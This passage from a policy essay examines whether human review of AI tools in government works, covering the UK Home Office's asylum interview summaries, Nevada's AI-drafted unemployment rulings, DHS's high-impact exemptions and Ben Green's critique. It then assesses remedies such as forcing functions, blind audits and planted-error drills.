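Since the rollout, specialists have checked only a small sample of summaries. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, and 45 (22%) failed. A second review covered 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's estimate that the Home Office processed 70,000 cases in those months, which would mean specialists checked about 0.3%.

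If 15% of 70,000 summaries were faulty, caseworkers received about 10,500 faulty ones in four months. This is a rough upper estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced and some cases may not have needed a new one. In the pilot, specialists had removed faulty summaries before caseworkers received them, but nobody did so during these four months.

The failure rate may also miss many omissions. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a summary fails on the specialists' marking form if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score on that question alone cannot fail it. The pilot did remove summaries with missing information, so by its standard the live failure rate could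 be higher than 22%. However, a specialist might well fail a summary with a large gap as "not useful".

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth rightly warns that voluntary reports always undercount faults. But if thousands of summaries were faulty, caseworkers either failed to notice nearly all of them or did not think them worth reporting.

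APS has no equivalent sampling. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of it had stopped.

It is also unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. Saving 23 minutes on a transcript therefore need not lead to more decisions, although staff losses or a greater emphasis on quality, rather than the summaries, could explain the slowdown.

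### Why caseworkers miss omissions

Suppose an applicant says on page 31 of her transcript that the police came to her sister's house after she fled. If the summary wrongly states that the police never looked for her, a caseworker who doubts this can search the transcript for "police" and find the mistake in a minute or two. But if the summary leaves out the visit, it contains no statement about it for the caseworker to doubt. To find the omission, the caseworker would have to read the whole transcript, which took about 72 minutes in the pilot. Reading the summary as well makes the job longer than it was before the tool.

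In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left this out to keep the tool simple. Page references would make false statements quicker to check, but they would not help with omissions, because a missing fact has no reference.

Ministers maintain both that the tool saves time and that caseworkers read everything. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. A more charitable explanation is that caseworkers may read the full transcript, put the case aside, and later use the summary as a reminder instead of rereading the transcript. Some pilot users described the summary as a refresher. Used this way, it does less harm, because the caseworker has already seen any fact the summary omits. The Home Office did not measure first and second readings separately,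 so the pilot does not show which one the summary replaced.

The ministry's routine quality checks cover whether a caseworker considered all the documents submitted. According to Alsherif and Deen, caseworkers do not have to compare the AI's text with its source, so how well they check depends on the individual. Many are new to the work. Turnover among asylum decision-makers was 42.2% in the year to May 2025, and those who left had typically stayed about 11 months. A caseworker who has read few transcripts has less idea of what a summary should contain. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summaries are more likely to misrepresent people whose first language is not English.

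Applicants are the people most likely to notice a missing fact. They can correct the record of their interview, but they cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it has used AI.

Invented sources are easier to catch, as the faulty court orders showed. In *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*, Betty de G. (July 2026) reported that the Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child based on an official note that a senior judge found had probably never existed. In *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, Mach (2026) described a Canadian case in which a judge faulted an adjudicator for relying on a "phantom" citation when removing a man's refugee status. Neither case proves that a language model was involved, because officials can get a reference wrong without AI.

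The Disclosure and Barring Service, another British agency, decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Illingworth (2026) reports in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* that the agency now attaches an AI summary to every referral, about 1,200 a month, and has published no accuracy figure. A summary that leaves out a relevant fact could help to bar a harmless person or clear a dangerous one.

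### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment agency bought a tool, built with Google, to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. When someone appeals, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and issues a written decision. The new tool reviews the hearing and the documents, looks up the relevant law and writes a draft for the referee to approve. Gizmodo reported that it also retrieves earlier appeals, which should make rulings more consistent but could repeat old mistakes.

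Nevada signed the contract in August 2024, and the whole project costs $2.6 million. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch, delayed by poor accuracy, was weeks away. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems. A later opinion column in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, states that the tool is now in use and that claimants cannot opt out.

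The contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. This is a risky way to measure accuracy because a worker who approves drafts without reading them closely will make the tool look more accurate.

The agency expects a draft to take five minutes and its review another 10 to 30. Writing a ruling without AI took three hours on average, according to The Nevada Independent. The table assumes that a referee spends an eight-hour day on rulings and one draft in ten is wrong.

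| How the referee works | Rulings in a day | Wrong drafts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Writes each ruling (3 hours) | 2 or 3 | No drafts |
| Reviews each draft for 30 minutes | 16 | 1 or 2 |
| Reviews each draft for 10 minutes | 48 | about 5 |
| Keeps up with one draft every 5 minutes | 96 | 9 or 10 |

In eight hours, the tool could produce 96 drafts, while a referee who spent half an hour on each could review 16. To keep up, the agency would need six referees who held no hearings. It could instead let drafts wait, but then the referees' reading time would limit how much the tool sped up appeals. Otherwise, referees would have to read faster, and a critic quoted in Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* thought the hoped-for savings would require a "very cursory" review.

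Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reported officials' claim that the process had become four times quicker. The article appeared ten months before the delayed launch, so the claim cannot describe live cases. At that speed, a three-hour job would take 45 minutes, leaving 40 for review, which is more than the agency now expects. A referee can decide the simplest appeals by hand in ten minutes, which is less time than AI drafting and review take together.

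Nevada's referees have an advantage over many officials who read a summary, because they hold the hearing. A referee who remembers a witness explaining why she missed a shift can notice that the draft leaves it out. Referees are most likely to catch such omissions when they review the draft soon after the hearing and have not held dozens of others in between. In its entry for an award from NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, Nevada says the tool frees referees for "critical analysis". They will have more time for it only if the agency does not use the time saved to give them more appeals.

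### Draft regulations at the US Transportation Department

In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. Mistakes in the department's regulations can affect everyone who flies or lives near a gas pipeline.

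Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, a process that can otherwise take months or years. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had said that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. One employee came away thinking the staff's job would be to proofread.

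Reviewing a draft takes longer here than in Nevada because the documents are longer. If a draft rule and its explanation total 30,000 words, an employee reading 250 words a minute needs two hours to read it once, six times as long as Gemini took to write it. Checking it against the statute, earlier rules and safety evidence could take weeks. The department has also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

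During the demonstration, Gemini produced something resembling a proposed regulation, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law. Any experienced rule writer would notice that, but a missing exemption for one type of aircraft would be much harder to spot in a document that otherwise looked complete.

A proposed regulation, unlike an asylum summary, normally goes out for public comment before it takes effect. Airlines, unions and safety groups can then point out what the department has missed. This check is valuable only if staff read the comments, and federal agencies already use AI to sort them.

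### An Agriculture Department official on staff cuts

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about IT and network security, so his remark is not evidence that the department has dropped human review of food aid or farm payments.

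Rojas was unusually frank about the cost of review. An agency that requires a person to check every output must pay for that person's time, and if it cuts staff while its software produces more, it will eventually have to check less. At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

Rojas proposed letting AI agents run without a person only if the agents had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks and had a strong system for managing risk. Those conditions make sense for network security, because an agent with few privileges can do limited damage before staff notice. But they would do little to protect an asylum applicant, because a summariser with access only to the transcript can still leave out the most important fact.

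## The argument that human-review rules legitimise machine decisions

Rudolf Rojas thought human review had become unaffordable. Green has a more basic objection. Rules that require review may do harm even when an agency pays for the reviewers, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe. The argument has three premises:

1. Officials cannot reliably do the checking that the rules assume.
2. Legislators, courts and the public accept algorithms because an official checks them.
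3. When an algorithm causes harm, the official who approved its output takes the blame, instead of the leaders who adopted it and the company that sold it.

If all three are true, a human-review rule gives people confidence without protection.

### Green's evidence

Experiments on automation bias and studies of bail judges' overrides support the claim that officials are bad at checking algorithms' recommendations. One reason to expect this, according to Green, is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

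The usual remedies are disappointing too. In studies that Green cites, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. An official who tries to balance the score against other considerations may not notice that seeing it has already changed how much weight they give to risk.

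A Stanford analysis cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) qualifies the finding on explanations. It found that explanations can reduce over-reliance if using them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. In Spatola's own research, however, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors.

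Green's main example of a court accepting an algorithm because of human review is *Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered its own doubts about COMPAS by pointing to judges' discretion. Green finds this contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, yet the court upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the score had not changed it. Green argues that a court that distrusts a score should keep it away from judges until it improves, and that an agency whose algorithm needs frequent overrides should fix the algorithm or stop using it.

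That is too strict when the missing information is new. A child-welfare worker who considers an injury too recent for the score to reflect is not making up for a bad tool.

The evidence on blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

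Some regulators now agree with much of this argument. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. EDPS (2025) warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and that the human should not serve to "deflect accountability" for the system's decisions.

### Blame, liability and appearances

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator with little control takes the blame, and this protects the technology's reputation.

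One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the plane in the control of two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They stalled the plane. The official report also listed training and the feedback from the plane's systems among the causes, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already begun replacing the type of sensor that failed.

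Certification rules made it likely that pilots would be blamed for failed handovers from autopilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can be at fault when the handover goes wrong. Human-review rules can shift blame in the same way. Once an official has the power to change a result, the algorithm's mistake is treated as the official's failure to correct it.

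Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, addresses liability and uses "quasi-automation" to describe a fully automated system with a person added as a rubber stamp. The examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and social media moderation. Green draws on Wagner's article to argue that laws against "solely" automated decisions can encourage this arrangement. Wagner et al. (2025) later asked what options, data and time such reviewers have, and what liability they bear. If an agency gives a reviewer full liability but only a few seconds per case, the reviewer is liable for decisions they cannot control.

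Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, separate a person's real influence on a decision from the appearance of it.

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to decide | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| A machine appears to decide | Faux automation | Full automation |

"Skeuomorphic" describes something that keeps the look of an older design, as an electric candle does. Rubber-stamping is skeuomorphic, although a real official is present and people are mistaken only about what the official does.

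A person who believes an official made the decision may spend an appeal disputing the official's judgment when the fault is in the algorithm's score. Voters cannot debate whether to automate asylum or benefits decisions if officials still appear to make them. Agencies have a reason to maintain this appearance even where no law requires review, because some people feel alienated by a process without humans.

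### Homeland Security's exempted tools

A current American policy is a test case for whether human review makes an algorithm acceptable. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test these tools before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators and offer appeals where appropriate. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tools, but pilots are exempt and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements.

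The memo presumes some uses are high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects and assessing risk in immigration cases. An official can still determine in writing that a particular tool does not meet the definition. Under the memo, a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used this exemption often. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". For most of the 46, DHS's explanation was that the tool only supports decisions.

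One of them is ELITE, a Palantir product that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since June 2025. It uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. Its DHS entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, gives two main reasons for the exemption: the output is only address data, and officers "review and validate" it before deciding what to do as part of a full investigation.

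This reasoning has merit because the model does not assess whether anyone should be deported, and an officer can compare an address with the warrant in seconds. If officers do that and confirm by other means that the person lives there, the software does little more than save them some reading.

However, an address determines which door officers knock on. The entry describes the output as leads, from which officers pick the "actionable" ones. An address can match the warrant perfectly and still be years out of date, and the entry gives no figure for how often officers reject an address. The exemption also frees ICE from the testing and monitoring that could show whether officers catch bad addresses, so DHS is relying on officers' review to avoid the safeguards that would test that review.

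DHS's case is stronger for an Anduril border surveillance tower, which detects moving objects, judges whether they are likely to be people and alerts agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. The objection is fair, since sending officers is itself an action, but agents can see for themselves whether the object is a person, so a false alert is easy to correct.

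Froude also argues that people cannot unsee an AI's output, so it always becomes part of the basis for what they do next. This argument is too broad, because almost any output influences its reader a little, and nearly every tool would then count as high-impact.

DHS has not exempted all its immigration enforcement tools, contrary to what Froude suggests. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS classed 35 law-enforcement uses as high-impact. They include ICE's face and fingerprint app, although it only shows an officer possible matches, so DHS does not always treat an officer's involvement as enough to exempt a tool. However, the label did not bring immediate protection. ICE began using the app in May 2025, and DHS's original inventory entry for it, *Mobile Fortify*, still listed its testing, impact assessment, fail-safe and appeal process as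 "in progress".

DHS filled in most of the missing safeguards in July 2026, three months late, and changed some classifications. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS removed a traveller identity tool's high-impact status without explanation, along with the risk information it had already published about the tool. DHS also removed the status from a visa database, explaining that the database works as an advanced search function. An airport screening tool became high-impact.

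DHS used the same reasoning before the memo, exempting tools under the Biden administration's test for "rights-impacting" AI because a human reviewed the output, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

The inventory supports Green's claim that human review helps an agency justify an algorithm. But it was DHS that treated review as an excuse, when it applied the definition in M-25-21 to its own tools. The memo's text does not make review an excuse. In the SCHUFA case, a court decided a similar question using findings about what banks did. Under M-25-21, the agency that wants to use the tool decides the question first, and its own description of its officers' work may be the only evidence.

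### What reviewers can do besides catching errors

Green mostly judges reviewers by whether they improve decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that a person may be included in the process for other reasons, and that lawmakers should specify which. It identifies nine possible roles, which can overlap. The table lists five, with an assessment of how far a rubber-stamping official can still perform each.

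| Role | What the person is there to do | What remains under rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, fit the result to the case | Nothing |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Little, if the official can no longer decide unaided |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that help people accept the decision | Reasons that may not be the real ones |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | A polite hearing that cannot change the result |
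| Accountability | Answer for the result | Blame without control |

Accuracy is a poor measure of most of these. A claimant may reasonably want to explain herself to a person even if software would be right more often. Green does not deny this and accepts that individual justice needs human judgment where a decision involves ethics or context.

But the official needs some influence over the decision to perform most of these roles properly. Tammy Dobbs's nurse in Arkansas, for example, could listen to her but not restore her hours of care. Talking to someone who has no power to help may be worse than filling in a form, because it raises hopes.

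Human review can still limit harm by slowing the process down, even when the reviewer notices no errors. If an investigator had needed to sign each of Michigan's automated fraud accusations, the agency might have accused fewer people before discovering its mistake. This benefit disappears when an agency speeds up review to keep pace with the software.

A law that specifies the official's role can also require what the official needs to perform it. If the role is to hear people out, the law should guarantee a meeting before the decision and the power to act on what the official learns. If the role is to answer for the result, the official needs access to the evidence and enough time to study it. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

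### Whether decisions would be worse without review

Someone who accepts that officials review badly might still prefer bad review to none. The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment supports this view, because professionals often disagreed with a discriminatory program and so weakened the effect of its bias. American bail research provides evidence against this view, since most judges in one large city made release decisions less accurate by overriding the algorithm.

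Green objects to what the promise of human review permits, but does not propose letting algorithms decide alone. When an agency adopts an algorithm with human review, an official who used to decide without it now decides with it. Defenders of human-review rules tend to compare this arrangement with full automation, which makes the rules look protective. For someone applying for a benefit, the more useful comparison is with the official who used to decide alone.

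The algorithm sometimes does better on that comparison. In one Colorado trial, children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when child-welfare teams could see a risk score, although the result needs replication. A human-review rule that helped a county adopt such a tool would have done some good, even if staff rarely corrected the score. Legitimising an algorithm is harmful only when officials' use of it makes decisions worse or less fair.

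### Which premises survive

The claim that officials cannot do the checking is too strong. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners overrode many wrong scores. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove that review works well, though, because the bail judges often disagreed with the algorithm and mostly made worse decisions when they did. Green also says that how far better design could improve review is an open question, and considers it promising to have officials record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's output. Lawmakers still cannot assume that officials will catch an algorithm's mistakes merely because they have the power to. This weaker claim is enough for Green's argument, since most human-review rules depend on that assumption.

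The claim that human review makes algorithms acceptable is the best supported. The Wisconsin court relied on judges' discretion, and DHS cites its officers' checks. It does not explain every adoption, because Michigan let software decide fraud cases alone. Human review also does not always satisfy regulators. Austria's data protection authority banned the AMAS job-seeker scores even though advisers had the final say.

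The claim about blame is only partly right. The Detroit case fits it, as do the two American federal judges who blamed their faulty orders on an intern and a law clerk. In the largest scandals, however, higher levels of government bore responsibility. The Dutch government resigned over childcare benefits, Michigan paid compensation, and a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry liable in a VioGén case.

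Elish's work helps explain the difference. Moral crumple zones tend to form right after a sudden, well-publicised accident. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Benefits scandals also emerge slowly, and they involve thousands of similar cases, so blaming one caseworker's carelessness is much harder than blaming a detective for a single wrongful arrest.

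Experiments also complicate the claim about blame. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book based on experiments with 5,904 people, found that delegating work to AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command. This finding concerns delegation without an official who approves each result. Adding one might shift blame back down, as Green fears, but the finding does not establish that it would.

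The argument still gives a strong reason not to treat human review as grounds for trusting an algorithm, but only a weak reason not to have people review decisions. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed review works. By that standard, DHS could cite officers' checks in ELITE's favour only after measuring how many wrong addresses those checks catch.

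## What has been tried to make human review effective

To meet Green's standard, an agency would need a review process that catches errors and proof that it does. Researchers have tested several changes to the reviewer's job, mostly in online experiments. Airports have long used one of the more promising methods, which is to plant fake threats and see whether staff notice them.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the recommendation

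An agency can hide the recommendation until the official has entered a decision. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts the habit of accepting what is on the screen. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps online with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

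| Participants who picked the right ingredient to replace | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing design | 57% | 27% |

Designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's recommendation more than tripled their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. The three designs tested did not differ significantly, so having people answer before they see the recommendation may work no better than making them wait 30 seconds for it.

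A later experiment closer to an official's job was less encouraging. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the AI's estimate contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the estimate, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But when the first group then saw the estimate and could confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right final answer, compared with 34% of people who confirmed or changed the estimate without judging first. That difference could easily be chance.

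Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong estimate. Another 67 chose "medium", and 58 gave the right answer. An agency that counted overrides would have recorded an override rate of 83% for this case, although only 39% of the answers were correct.

An agency that kept the answers officials gave before seeing the AI's estimates would lose the AI's help when it is right. In the other two cases, 63% of people who had seen the AI's correct estimates got both right, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen them.

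Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Their reluctance to switch protects good first answers only if confident people are usually right.

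Douglas County's child-welfare teams form a view before they see the algorithm's score. Officials elsewhere who had to record their own judgment first could get around the requirement by entering a placeholder, such as "medium", and waiting for the recommendation. Software can lock the first entry, and a manager can then look for officials who always enter the same answer or always switch to the algorithm's.

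### Reasons for agreement as well as disagreement

Asking officials to give reasons for every decision would remove the incentive Home Office caseworkers have to agree with the algorithm, but there is little direct evidence that it would make officials more careful. A written reason is also weak proof of thought if an official can paste in a standard sentence or have a chatbot write it.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, proposes that every important decision should be recorded with a note of what would have changed it. A benefits official might write: "I stopped the payment because the employer reported wages for March. A letter showing that the job ended in February would have changed my decision." A second official can then look for the letter. Lumbroso judges such a record by whether another reader can use it to predict what the decision-maker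 would do if the facts changed. He illustrates the idea with software projects and has not tested it in a controlled experiment.

He also uses Virginia's courts to show what happens without such records. Judges there used their discretion differently for defendants of different races who had the same risk score. The state counted how often judges followed its sentencing recommendations but did not require them to record their reasons for these discretionary choices. Researchers found the pattern only later, when they analysed many cases together.

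Writing reasons for 100 decisions would take three hours and 20 minutes at two minutes each. An agency could reduce this time by requiring reasons for only a random sample of decisions, as long as officials didn't learn which cases were in the sample until after they had decided them.

### Time for each case

An official who handles 100 cases in a 7.5-hour day without breaks has 4.5 minutes for each. If the official spends two of those minutes writing a reason, 2.5 remain for reading the file. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the official can do 30 a day, and the agency needs more than three officials for the same 100 cases.

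The agency could instead divide the time unevenly. Two minutes each on 80 simple cases would leave 14.5 minutes for each of the other 20. But somebody has to identify the simple cases first, and agencies often give that job to an algorithm, as the Dutch benefits office did.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend that American benefits agencies add reviewers as caseloads grow and stop rewarding speed. They acknowledge that the cost of oversight will probably offset some of the savings agencies hope to gain from AI. They also suggest that agencies consider deciding in the applicant's favour when they cannot review a case on time.

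That last proposal would give an agency a financial reason to hire enough reviewers, but it could also lead officials to rush out refusals just before a deadline. It suits benefits better than child protection, where neither investigating a family nor leaving it alone is a safe default.

EU law lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, which limits how long they work without a break rather than how many bags they see. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a study of such limits, notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, but detection fell faster as the shift went on.

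Officials can easily get around a minimum time per case by leaving a file open while they do something else. Time logs can therefore reveal reviews that were too short, but not whether a long one was careful.

### Audits of accepted recommendations

To find careless acceptances, an agency can take a random sample of accepted recommendations and have a second official decide each case without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

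Auditing a small sample of accepted recommendations can reveal a serious problem. If 5% of accepted recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one error. At half an hour per case, the audit takes 30 hours. Measuring the error rate precisely would take many more cases, and the second official who rechecks them will also miss some errors.

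Second reviews have uncovered thousands of false fraud findings that Michigan's investigators had upheld, as well as wrongful denials by American insurers. Some Home Office managers have to check samples of both accepted and rejected recommendations.

An agency can weaken an audit by letting the audited office choose the files or by showing the auditor the original answer. An auditor who relies on the same faulty database will repeat its mistakes.

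Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that senior staff should investigate any sudden drop in the override rate. They also want senior staff to correct recurring faults in the algorithm instead of leaving front-line staff to override its recommendations case by case.

### Planted errors

Audits and override rates require someone to work out which recommendations were wrong. An agency can avoid this by planting errors itself, since it then knows where they are. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that randomly showed baggage screeners images of guns and other threats. Many airports now use such software. It adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray scans of about 1–4% of passengers' bags, records whether the screener presses the alarm button and gives immediate feedback. EU rules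 require more training for screeners who score too low.

The planted images may also keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Wrong recommendations are rare in a good system too, so officials may miss them for the same reason.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they caught testers who tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted images measure screeners' ability to detect real items, though it does not prove that the images improve that ability.

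Suppose an agency plants ten wrong recommendations among an official's cases, and the official has a 50% chance of catching each one, whether or not they catch the others. The chance of catching all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A short test can therefore expose weak review, but requiring a perfect score would also fail most good reviewers.

| Share of errors the official normally catches | Chance of catching all ten | Chance of catching at least eight |
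|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 70% | 3% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |

A pass mark of eight separates the 50% reviewer from the 90% reviewer fairly well, but it says little about the one in between. Buser and colleagues found that they needed about 100 planted images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

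new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the original reliability. With r = 0.7 and k = 0.1, a test of ten images has a reliability of only 0.19. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when the results have consequences for individuals, which would take about 170 images. If 3% of cases were planted, an official handling 100 cases a day would see 170 in about 57 working days. An official handling 20 a day would need 283, which is more than a working year.

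These numbers come from X-ray images, so they are only a guide for case files. They suggest that ten planted cases per person are better for judging an office than for disciplining individuals. Fifty officials with ten each would produce 500 results, enough to estimate the office's overall catch rate to within about four percentage points.

Staff can game the test by learning to recognise the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for those projected onto bags. In a benefits office, a fictitious claimant with no history in other databases might be just as easy to spot.

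An official can also score well on planted errors by rejecting everything that looks slightly suspicious, so the agency should also count rejections of sound recommendations. Managers can cheat by planting only obvious errors. If caseworkers use AI summaries, some of the planted errors should be facts left out of the summary, because those are the hardest to notice.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the use of planted errors to testing staff who use AI advice. The organisation would choose mistakes that a competent person would avoid without the AI, assess the risks, run the drill and then check that nobody was harmed. Staff who missed the mistakes would first get a warning and later, if necessary, a training course. If many people failed, the organisation might redesign the process or stop using the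 AI.

Hunter and colleagues have not tested this proposal in a workplace. They warn that drills could make staff anxious, teach them to distrust good advice or push them towards AI tools that nobody monitors. In government, the main danger is that a planted refusal reaches a real claimant. An agency would have to use fictitious claims or intercept every planted decision before it took effect.

### Evidence and public approval before use

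All these measures depend on an agency wanting to know how well its human review works. Green proposes a two-stage process that would require agencies to find out before adopting an algorithm.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report showing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be off limits no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, Green considers how much the decision needs individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous testing, openness and the stakes.

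| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows it helps | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows it helps |

If an agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must also show that they can check the algorithm's recommendations and that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the officials' decisions after launch.

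In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm. Green's model for cities is a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use the public comment procedure they already follow for new regulations. Public approval matters even if review works well, because accurate review cannot settle whether police should use facial recognition at all.

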